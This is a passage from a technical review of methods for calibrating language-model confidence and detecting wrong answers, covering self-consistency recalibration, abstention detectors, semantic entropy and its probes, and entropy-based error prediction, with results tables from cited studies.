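Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), from the same paper, replaces correctness with self-consistency, the probability that a second, independently sampled answer matches the first. Measuring this for one question takes many samples, so BASC samples only two answers per question and pools the results across questions. If 100 questions have a token probability near 0.9 and the second answer matches the first on 70 of them, average self-consistency in that group is about 0.7, though it remains unknown for each question. BASC then uses isotonic regression on these matches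 to fit a function that maps the old score to a new confidence and never decreases as the score rises. After fitting, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

BASC can recalibrate either the token probability or the output of a classifier that it first trains on the model's internal features to predict whether a second answer will match. The tests covered 36 combinations of nine reasoning models and five datasets, each with 400 unlabelled questions for fitting.

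| Source of confidence | ECE, mathematics | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, no correction | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.66 |
| BASC with token probability | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.65 |
| BASC with a trained classifier, five answers per training question | 0.045 | 0.123 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with 100 sampled answers | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.84 |
| Recalibration with correctness labels | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.73 |

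BASC with token probability leaves the ranking almost unchanged. The trained classifier ranks answers somewhat better, but much worse than sampling 100 answers per question does.

If new questions resemble those used for fitting, BASC guarantees that, for any score, the gap between confidence and average self-consistency shrinks towards zero as the number of fitting questions grows. The proven bound on this gap shrinks slowly, roughly as the inverse sixth root of that number, so halving it takes about 64 times as many questions. The guarantee does not cover correctness. A bound on the gap between confidence and accuracy must also include the gap between self-consistency and accuracy at each confidence level, which cannot be measured from unlabelled data.

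Fitting on the target's own questions matters, even without labels. Applying BASC to a different factual dataset from the one it learned from raised its average ECE from 0.094 to 0.180 with token probability, and from 0.119 to 0.157 with a classifier trained on two answers per question. Between mathematics datasets, the version with token probability did worse than no correction, and the classifier's ECE was 0.095, only slightly below the 0.101 of the raw token probabilities.

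### Errors that a model repeats

If a model answers "Sydney" every time it is asked for the capital of Australia, its self-consistency on that question is 1 but its accuracy is 0. BASC would learn to be confident in such answers. These consistent errors seem to be more common with facts than with mathematics, since agreement among 100 samples had an ECE of 0.144 on factual questions and 0.037 on mathematics in the table.

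*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how common these errors are, counting an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with size, while other errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of mistakes in larger models, which weakens BASC's central assumption.

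A score based on agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the other errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The latter figures are low partly because the test selected errors on which all the samples agreed. A different model may still expose these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

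## Classifiers that use output confidence to decide when to abstain

Unlike temperature scaling, an error detector can substantially change which answers a model withholds. The simplest detectors use only the model's output probabilities and the text of the question and answer. Such a detector is worth training only if it ranks answers better than raw confidence does, including on questions unlike its training questions.

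### Coverage and accuracy

The model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually raises accuracy. In the earlier ten-answer example, a model using the two-level method has 100% coverage and 60% accuracy if it answers every question. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the five answers with a confidence of 0.8, so coverage falls to 50% and accuracy rises to 80%.

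One way to compare detectors is by their coverage at a fixed accuracy. A perfect ranking puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, a perfect ranking lets it give those 60 answers plus 15 wrong ones before accuracy drops below 80%, so the highest possible coverage at 80% accuracy is 75%.

### A detector tested on unfamiliar questions

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) trained BERT, an early language model, to answer SQuAD questions by selecting a few words from the passage. The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% on five other datasets, whose passages came from news articles, web pages and Wikipedia. Abstaining on every question from those five datasets would therefore have discarded many correct answers.

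Kamath and colleagues built a detector to predict whether the model's answer was right. The detector was a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, and its inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that the model had not trained on and 1,600 questions from one outside dataset. They tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from a different outside dataset. The results are averages over all 20 ways of choosing the two outside datasets.

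| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 48% | 21% |
| Raw confidence, after training the model on the outside dataset too | 52% | 23% |
| Detector trained on SQuAD only | 54% | 27% |
| Detector trained on SQuAD and the outside dataset | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect ranking | 75% | 67% |

At 80% accuracy, the detector raised coverage from 48% to 56%, which closed 29% of the gap to a perfect ranking. A detector trained on the same number of examples from SQuAD alone reached 54%, so more than two thirds of the gain required no outside data. These figures measure only the ranking, because they use whichever threshold gives 80% accuracy on the test questions. A threshold chosen in advance might give a different accuracy.

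The detector's advantage came largely from inputs other than the top probability. Without passage length, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56% to 52%, and without the second to fifth probabilities it fell to 54%. Leaving out only the top probability lowered coverage by less than a percentage point, but leaving out all five probabilities lowered it to 25%.

### Why outside data helped

At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions from SQuAD but 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions from elsewhere. A confidence threshold has to accept or reject both groups together, and an equal mix of them is right only 62.5% of the time. A detector that can partly tell the groups apart can accept more of the SQuAD answers and reject more of the others. A detector trained only on SQuAD can't learn how much less reliable the other answers are, because it has no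 examples of them.

Passage length helps tell the groups apart because it differs greatly between datasets. It can also predict errors within one dataset, since longer passages contain more possible answers. But recognising unfamiliar questions is not enough, because when Kamath and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier to predict only whether a question came from SQuAD, coverage at 80% accuracy was 38%, worse than with raw confidence.

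The detector beat raw confidence for every pair of outside datasets, and the margin was larger when the two datasets were similar. Examples from TriviaQA helped on SearchQA and vice versa; both datasets take their passages from web pages. No other dataset helped much on HotpotQA. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to HotpotQA's questions, which require combining several facts. Its short Wikipedia passages may also have made the detector's inputs more similar to those from SQuAD.

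The detector's gain over raw confidence almost disappeared when all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from the unfamiliar dataset. It had therefore learned mainly to compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones. Someone who asks only unfamiliar questions could get lower accuracy than the overall figure. When 80% of all accepted answers were right, 89% of those on SQuAD were right but only 60% of those on the other dataset.

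Kamath and colleagues also tested a method that needs no labels. It averages the model's confidence over 30 runs with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network in each run. With this method, the model could answer 57% of questions at 80% accuracy, slightly more than with the trained detector. Combining the two raised this to 60%, using 30 times the computation of a single run. When labelled examples from the target dataset were available, training the question-answering model on them and using its raw confidence worked better than training a detector.

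The advantage over raw confidence does not hold in general. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) compared abstention methods on 17 language datasets, using familiar, unfamiliar and deliberately difficult examples. No method consistently and considerably beat the maximum probability in all three settings, though the alternatives used extra labelled data or computation. The ranking of methods also changed between tasks. Dropout worked best on detecting duplicate questions but poorly on judging whether one sentence follows from another, especially with unfamiliar data.

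### Combining scores for closed models

Many commercial models don't expose their internal activations, so a detector has to rely on their outputs. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) combined three kinds of information about each answer from three GPT-4.1 models. They asked the model how likely its answer was to be right, sampled 20 more answers and measured in several ways how much these disagreed, and checked whether the model had correctly answered the 20 most similar questions in a labelled reference set. They then trained a logistic regression and a random forest on these inputs and kept whichever ranked answers better.

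The table shows AUROCs for the largest of the three models. The third column gives the best single measure of disagreement between sampled answers.

| Dataset | Stated confidence | Disagreement | Classifier without sampled answers | Full classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.747 | 0.770 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
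| SciQ (science exams) | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.667 | 0.782 |

The full classifier beat the best single score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and its average gain across all 12 was 0.03. Without the sampled answers, it beat stated confidence by only about 0.015 on average. Past performance on similar questions therefore helped a little, and much of the benefit came from combining stated confidence with disagreement. The largest gain for this model was on Natural Questions, where the two scores were about equally good on their own.

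The classifier had less of an advantage in calibration. Rescaling the stated confidence with a single temperature gave a lower ECE than the full classifier in five of the 12 cases and the same ECE in one. The classifier had a lower ECE in the other six, sometimes by a lot. On SimpleQA, for example, the largest model's ECE was 0.183 with temperature scaling and 0.040 with the classifier.

Mbacke and colleagues conclude that the best type of classifier depends on the task. The random forest did better on Natural Questions with all three models and the logistic regression did slightly better on SimpleQA, but most of these differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The usefulness of the inputs varied far more between tasks. For the largest model, stated confidence outperformed disagreement by 0.24 on SciQ but did worse by 0.14 on SimpleQA. A classifier that learned from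 science questions to rely on stated confidence would probably do badly on SimpleQA.

They did not test whether the detector transfers, because they trained a new classifier for each dataset, a requirement they list as a limitation. Looking up similar questions also makes transfer harder, since a new task may have no close matches in the reference set. Their results do show what labelled data from the target task can add to confidence.

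### Structural features of the text

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in One Round*, looked for a signal that would still work on new subjects. Their detector judges answers from GPT-4o without sampling more of them. It passes the question and answer through BERT, which turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. It then computes 70 features of the path these lists trace from one token to the next, such as how smooth the path is, how long its steps are and how widely its points spread out. A set of decision trees converts the features into a probability that the answer is right.

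Yang and colleagues expect a model's internal states to change smoothly when it is confident and erratically when it is uncertain. But they measure BERT's states rather than GPT-4o's, so the features can reflect GPT-4o's uncertainty only to the extent that it shows in the wording.

They first trained and tested separate detectors on three datasets: FEVER (general factual claims), SciFact (scientific claims) and WikiBio (biographies). They also tried an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the meaning of a text. The AUROCs were:

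| Input to the detector | FEVER | SciFact | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural features | 0.573 | 0.460 | 0.543 |
| Embedding | 0.682 | 0.255 | 0.683 |
| Both | 0.683 | 0.335 | 0.686 |

The structural features were close to chance on all three datasets, and they improved on the embedding by at most 0.003 on the two where the embedding was useful. The AUROC of 0.255 on SciFact is too far below 0.5 to be due to chance on several hundred answers. It suggests that features associated with correct answers in SciFact's training examples were associated with wrong ones in its test examples.

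To test transfer, Yang and colleagues trained one detector on 5,455 answers pooled from the three datasets and also applied it to TruthfulQA, which was not in the training data. They report that the structural features did only slightly worse there, while the embedding's AUROC dropped sharply, but they plot these results without giving the numbers. The structural features' stability is weak evidence of transfer because their AUROCs on the training datasets, between 0.46 and 0.57, were already near chance and could not fall much.

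### When a second signal repeats the first

A second signal helps only if it separates right answers from wrong ones among outputs with the same confidence. Suppose 100 answers have a confidence of 0.8 and 80 are right. If a second signal splits them into halves that are 95% and 65% right, a detector can use it to improve the ranking. If both halves are 80% right, the signal adds nothing, however well it predicts errors by itself. In symbols, it is redundant when

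P(correct | confidence, signal) = P(correct | confidence)

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Maximum probability and entropy ranked the 10,000 test images almost identically, with a rank correlation that rounds to 1.000.

| Signals | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.9230 | 8 |
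| Entropy | 0.9233 | 8 |
| Both | 0.9235 | 8 |
| Feature distance | 0.8224 | 48 |
| All three | 0.8814 | 34 |

The feature distance measures how far an image's internal representation lies from the average for its predicted class. Its rank correlation with confidence was only about 0.39, so the two measures differed substantially, yet adding the distance made error detection clearly worse. Extra information can't lower the best possible AUROC, because a detector can always give it zero weight, so the problem must lie in how the logistic regression combined the signals.

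Gogulapati suggests a likely cause but didn't test it. Most images have a confidence near 1, so confidences of 0.999 and 0.99 differ by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. A typical difference in distance can outweigh that and reverse the order of the two images. The regression minimises log loss, which doesn't directly reward a good ranking, and it had only 76 errors to learn from. The Brier score was only slightly worse with distance (0.0535) than without it (0.0533). The experiment covers one training run and one simple distance measure, so a better measure or another way of combining distance with confidence might work.

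Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether a prediction is more trustworthy if it stays the same after small changes to the image. They made six mild changes, such as a slight blur or a two-degree rotation, and counted how often the predicted class did not change. Across 16 combinations of classifier and dataset, this stability score had an average AUROC of 0.70. But adding it to a detector that already used confidence and margin raised the AUROC by only 0.001. Also adding a measure of how much the confidence changed lowered the AUROC by 0.001. Computing the scores made each prediction 8 to 15 times slower.

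They also show why the margin already contains most of this information. If the top two logits are 3 apart and no logit moves by more than 1, the margin shrinks by at most 2, so the prediction can't change. Whether it changes therefore depends on the margin and on how far the logits move. Stability can add information to the original logits only if right and wrong predictions with the same logits tend to move differently. Kalita and Singh tested this by comparing images with similar margins, and found that the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance.

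A feature can also be redundant because it combines other features. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, predicted errors from how improbable each word of the input was according to a language model. One of their features combined a word's improbability with a penalty for high entropy, meaning spread-out predictions. It contributed the least, because improbability and entropy were already separate features.

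### When a second signal adds information

Adding a confidence signal is more likely to provide new information if it comes from a different source than if it is another calculation on the same one. In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026), eight geometric measures had average correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 with one another for the two models tested. Combining them did no better than choosing one, but they complemented the disagreement between sampled answers. For computer programs, *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) combined token entropy with two other signals, one based on generated tests. The combination was best or tied for best with all five models on all four benchmarks.

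Combining scores from the same run can still help if they differ enough. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) reports that four scores from a single decoding run reached an AUROC of 0.878 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.844 for one of them alone. But across eight settings, adding that score to the other three gained only 0.001 to 0.023. Simply averaging scores is less dependable. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested models that operate software through its graphical interface, and the average of two scores beat the best single score in only 29 of 100 cases.

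Output confidence is also a poor signal that a question has no valid answer, because a model may still answer confidently. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), classifiers using output confidence detected such questions with AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for classifiers that read the model's activations.

A signal that is redundant on ordinary data can become useful when something distorts the confidence. Kalita and Singh found this with random noise added to images, which made classifiers overconfident by 38 points on average. A slight blur removes part of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on it. On noisy images, a score based on blurring alone had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. To use this in a combined detector, though, they needed labelled examples of similar noise:

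| Data used to train the combined detector | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |
| Other corruptions, with no noise of any kind | 0.002 |

A detector trained without noisy images cannot learn to give stability more weight on them. The stability signals can also make detection worse on a new kind of shift. When Kalita and Singh held out blurred images instead, adding the stability signals lowered the AUROC of a detector trained on the other corruptions by 0.046.

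## Semantic entropy and probes trained to predict it

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so the entropy of its tokens mixes uncertainty about the wording with uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a model answers "Mary Shelley" half the time and "It was Mary Shelley" the other half. Its first token is equally likely to be "Mary" or "It", so that token has an entropy of 0.69 nats, even though the model always names the same author. A model that is asked for Australia's capital and answers "Canberra" half the time and "Sydney" the other half has the same first-token entropy, but it is wrong half the time. Semantic entropy distinguishes these cases because it measures entropy over meanings instead of wordings.

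### Semantic entropy from ten answers

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. The method samples several answers to the same question, typically ten, and groups those that mean the same thing. A separate language model judges whether one answer entails another, and two answers belong together only if each entails the other. For example, "Mary Shelley, in 1818" entails "Mary Shelley", but "Mary Shelley" doesn't entail "Mary Shelley, in 1818", so the two go in separate groups. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups, with each group's share of the answers as its probability.

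| Question | Ten sampled answers | Group sizes | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Frankenstein*? | "Mary Shelley" (3), "It was Mary Shelley" (2), "Mary Shelley wrote it" (2), three other wordings of the same answer (1 each) | 10 | 1.70 | 0 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | "Canberra" (3), "It's Canberra" (2), "The capital is Canberra" (1), "Sydney" (2), "It's Sydney" (1), "Melbourne" (1) | 6, 3 and 1 | 1.70 | 0.90 |

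For the second question, the groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the entropy. The maximum for ten answers is log 10, or 2.30, reached when no two answers mean the same thing. This version needs only the text of the answers. Another version weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to the answers in that group.

Ten samples give a coarse estimate of semantic entropy. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, all ten samples will match 35% of the time, giving a measured entropy of zero. The entailment models that group the answers can also make mistakes. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, report that these models often put "20" and "twenty" in separate groups, which raises the entropy even though the meaning is the same.

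### Fitting the sampling temperature

Temperature scaling barely changes how a classifier's predictions rank by confidence, but the sampling temperature can change how questions rank by semantic entropy. At a low temperature, the model produces the same answer repeatedly even when its uncertainty is high. In the 90% example, if each answer is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the usual answer to 0.988, and all ten samples then match 89% of the time. At a high temperature, answers vary even on questions where the model gives one answer a high probability.

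Earlier work used fixed temperatures of 0.5 or 1. Lamb and colleagues instead fitted one temperature to the correct answers' tokens, and compared it with a small network that sets a separate temperature for each token. These are AUROCs for detecting wrong answers from Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Sampling temperature | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.755 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.749 | 0.653 |
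| Separate temperature for each token | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.575 |
| One fitted temperature | 0.849 | 0.758 | 0.707 |

The fitted temperature did best on all three datasets, though on Natural Questions a temperature of 0.5 was slightly better for some versions that weight groups by probability. Lamb and colleagues argue that the network can lower its loss by adjusting meaningless filler words, while a single temperature has to suit the whole answer. They fitted on about 60,000 questions from each dataset and tested on the same dataset, so the results don't show whether a fitted temperature transfers to other datasets.

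### Predicting semantic entropy from one forward pass

Sampling ten answers to a question takes roughly ten times as much compute as sampling one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations while it processes a single answer.

The probe is a logistic regression trained to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low from the activations at one token, either the last token of the question or one at the end of the answer. The label for each training question came from the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers. The threshold between high and low was chosen to minimize the total squared distance between the entropies and the mean of their group. For entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.6 and 1.9, it would lie between 0.5 and 1.6.

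Training the probe requires no correctness labels, because its target is the semantic entropy computed from sampled answers. A probe on the question's last token can estimate this entropy before the model starts to answer.

The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was labelled high or low with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95. When Kossen and colleagues added passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions, average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had never trained on questions with passages. On the biomedical dataset BioASQ, however, the probes probably did well partly because many questions ask for a yes or a no. Such questions leave little room for answers with different meanings, so a probe can do well just by recognising the type of question.

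### Tests on unseen datasets

Kossen and colleagues compared these probes with correctness probes, the same kind of classifier trained to predict whether the model's answers were right. They trained each probe on one of four question-answering datasets and used it to detect wrong answers on the other three.

| Model | Answers | AUROC gain over correctness probes on unseen datasets (± standard error) |
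|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Short | 0.105 ± 0.035 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 0.099 ± 0.029 |
| Llama 2 7B | Short | 0.077 ± 0.013 |
| Llama 2 70B | Short | 0.079 ± 0.030 |
| Llama 2 70B | Full sentences | 0.022 ± 0.004 |
| Llama 3 70B | Full sentences | 0.062 ± 0.019 |

The two kinds of probe performed about equally well on the datasets used for training, with average AUROC differences between −0.020 and 0.028. The advantage of predicting entropy therefore appeared mainly when the probes were tested on other datasets. Full semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, still outperformed both probes. Kossen and colleagues show the AUROCs themselves only in charts. In later controlled re-tests, the semantic entropy probes did poorly.

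Kossen and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, while correctness depends on outside facts and sometimes noisy labels, so activations should contain more information about entropy. Their finding that probes predicted semantic entropy more accurately than correctness supports this. But a target can be easy to predict for reasons that don't transfer, as with the yes-or-no questions in BioASQ. Second, correctness probes may learn features specific to the training dataset, such as a subject on which the model is usually right. This would more directly explain why they do worse on new data, but the researchers did not test it.

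In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) also found an advantage for an entropy target, but only in calibration. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B to state the probability that an answer is wrong. One version learned from correctness labels, and the other from a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning, converted into probabilities with Platt scaling. They trained both versions on trivia and search questions, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

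| Training target | ECE, original datasets | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, original datasets | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.157 | 0.333 | 0.834 | 0.669 |
| Calibrated entropy | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.815 | 0.667 |

The ranking got worse by about the same amount for both targets. The test covered only one model and one new task, so the low ECE on GSM8K may be partly because the stated probabilities happened to be close to the error rate there.

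### Answers that are consistently wrong

The main objection to semantic entropy is that it is zero for errors the model repeats in every sample, such as always naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy has the same weakness, because its training labels mark such answers as low entropy.

These errors limit how far abstention can reduce the error rate. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the semantic entropy is zero for 45 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The strictest possible rule accepts only answers with zero entropy, and 18% of those (10 of 55) are wrong, so no threshold can achieve an error rate of 5%. This limit can't be inferred from the AUROC, which is 0.75 if entropy doesn't separate right from wrong among the remaining answers.

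In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found that many of Qwen3 4B's answers on TriviaQA had a semantic entropy of zero, including a number of wrong ones. A correctness probe gave these answers varying risk scores, often higher for the wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the probe had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for Qwen3 (0.888 against 0.844), but a lower one for Llama 3.2 3B (0.813 against 0.884).

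### Adding a correctness probe

Phillips and colleagues combined the two signals with a logistic regression on two features:

log odds of error = a + b × entropy score + c × (1 − probability of correctness from the probe)

The tests used four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, the last of which is a set of medical exam questions with the answer options removed. Each dataset had 1,000 questions, with 700 for training, 150 for choosing thresholds and 150 for testing. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models.

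| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
| Both probes | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy from ten samples | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy and correctness probe | 0.839 | 0.744 | 0.691 |

The two probes combined worked better than the entropy probe alone on every dataset. On TriviaQA, they almost matched full semantic entropy without needing its extra samples. But most of the gain came from the correctness probe, which did nearly as well by itself on MedicalQA.

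Adding the correctness probe to full semantic entropy raised its average AUROC only on TriviaQA, although Phillips and colleagues describe the AUROC gains as consistent across all three datasets. The probe helped in five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset and hurt in seven. Each combination had 150 test questions, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

The largest drop was for Ministral 8B on MedicalQA, from 0.772 to 0.628. The correctness probe had an AUROC of only 0.569 there, so the regression evidently gave the probe too much weight. This is probably because the regression was trained on the same questions as the probe, and a probe's predictions look more accurate on its training questions than on new ones. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this bias but consider it mild.

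They also chose thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 30%, and measured how far the actual error rates were from the targets. On TriviaQA, adding the correctness probe to semantic entropy reduced the average gap from 8.4 to 5.3 points. On BioASQ, adding the probe increased the average gap from 10.9 to 15.6 points, almost entirely because of Qwen3.

None of these tests involved transfer, because each regression was trained and tested on the same dataset. If correctness probes lose more accuracy on new data than entropy probes do, as Kossen and colleagues found, the weight fitted to the correctness probe will be too high for new data.

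### Different internal features for uncertainty and error

A correctness probe can improve on entropy alone only if the activations contain information about errors that entropy misses. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for such information in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

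They sorted answers to MMLU questions by correctness and by the entropy over the four options. The quarter with the lowest entropy counted as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain. Compared with confident correct answers, uncertainty features were more active on uncertain correct answers, incorrectness features were more active on confident wrong answers, and mixed features were more active on both. Llama had 700 uncertainty features, 255 incorrectness features and 102 mixed ones.

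Patel and colleagues then set selected features to zero as the model ran. Suppressing a single uncertainty feature lowered Llama's accuracy by as much as 10 points. Suppressing incorrectness features one at a time changed accuracy by only 0.03 points on average. Suppressing 55 mixed features together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut the average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21. Suppressing the same 55 features, without selecting new ones, also raised accuracy slightly on two other multiple-choice benchmarks.

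The fall in entropy probably made calibration much worse. A prediction with an entropy of 0.21 gives about 95% of the probability to one option, but the model was still right only 63% of the time.

The experiment supports a partial separation between uncertainty and error, but the evidence for features specific to error is weak. Classifiers using only the incorrectness features predicted errors at close to chance. When Patel and colleagues split answers at the median entropy instead of using only the highest and lowest quarters, just 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept that label, and most of the others became mixed. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. Three mixed features from one layer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 of output entropy. Patel and colleagues did not report whether combining these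 features with entropy would improve prediction.

### Training an entropy score on errors

Another approach is to start from entropy and adjust it using labelled errors. Zabolotnyi, Makarov and colleagues (2025), in *ALIEN*, did this for models that sort text into fixed classes, so their method uses the entropy over classes, not semantic entropy. They copy the classifier's final layer, keep the original for making predictions, and use the copy only to compute an entropy U between 0 and 1. At first, U equals the original entropy U₀. They then train the copy to minimise

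log loss of U as a prediction of error + α × average (U − U₀)² + β × squared change in the weights

The first term moves U towards 1 on wrong predictions and towards 0 on correct ones. The other two keep the score and the weights close to their initial values, which limits overfitting when the training data contain few errors.

ALIEN had the highest AUROC in 32 of 35 combinations of five models and seven datasets. Its average gain over plain entropy was about 0.02. Its average ECE was 0.084, compared with 0.126 for entropy and 0.094 for a score based on the largest probability. Copies that started from random weights instead of the trained layer did much worse. Linear probes trained from scratch usually did worse than plain entropy.

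Zabolotnyi and colleagues trained a new copy for every dataset, so they did not test transfer between tasks. The copied layer has one output per class, which makes it hard to use on a task with different classes.

### How entropy varies between subjects and models

How well entropy predicts errors varies widely, even among questions of the same format. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) measured token entropy on about 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The answers were one or two tokens long, so wording had little effect. A larger language model judged how much reasoning each question required. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors.

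| Questions | Phi-4 | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| History | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Few reasoning steps | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Many reasoning steps | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| All | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy detects missing knowledge better than faulty reasoning. This is plausible because a model that lacks a fact may spread its probability over several options, while a model that makes a calculation error can still put most of its probability on one wrong answer. But the number of reasoning steps explains only part of the variation. For Qwen 72B, entropy did worse on history and law than on mathematics. Results also differed more between models than between questions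 with few and many steps.

Entropy can work well on mathematics when the model writes out its reasoning. In *Think Just Enough*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) averaged token entropy over up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning from GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, mean entropy was 0.66 to 1.95 standard deviations higher for wrong answers than for right ones, though each test had only 30 problems and sometimes as few as four wrong answers.

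Llama 3.3 70B has not had the same reasoning training, and its average entropy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, was almost the same for right answers (0.242) as for wrong ones (0.255, p = 0.23). If the entropies are normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for the three reasoning models on the same questions. Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference between the models to reinforcement learning after pre-training, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

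An entropy threshold that separates right from wrong answers may not transfer to another model or dataset. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3's average entropy was 0.24 for right answers and 0.45 for wrong ones, so a threshold of 0.35 would separate them well. The same threshold would reject about 98% of GPT-OSS 20B's right answers to those problems, whose entropy averaged 0.72, and about 60% of Qwen3's right answers on GPQA Diamond, whose entropy averaged 0.40.

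Sharma and Chopra therefore set a threshold for each model and dataset, using the average entropy of right answers. They report that 5 to 10 examples are enough to estimate it, but that seems optimistic for Qwen3 on GPQA Diamond. With five right answers, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.10, while the entropy gap between right and wrong answers is only 0.16.

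## Hallucination detectors that recognised the task instead of the error

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the leading detectors' apparent success on the RAGTruth benchmark came from recognising which task had produced an output. The errors in RAGTruth are hallucinations, defined here as statements that the material in the prompt doesn't support.

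### RAGTruth and its three tasks

In *RAGTruth* (2024), Niu, Wu and colleagues collected nearly 18,000 responses from six language models. Human annotators labelled each response and marked any hallucinated words. Researchers still test detectors on the dataset, for example in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

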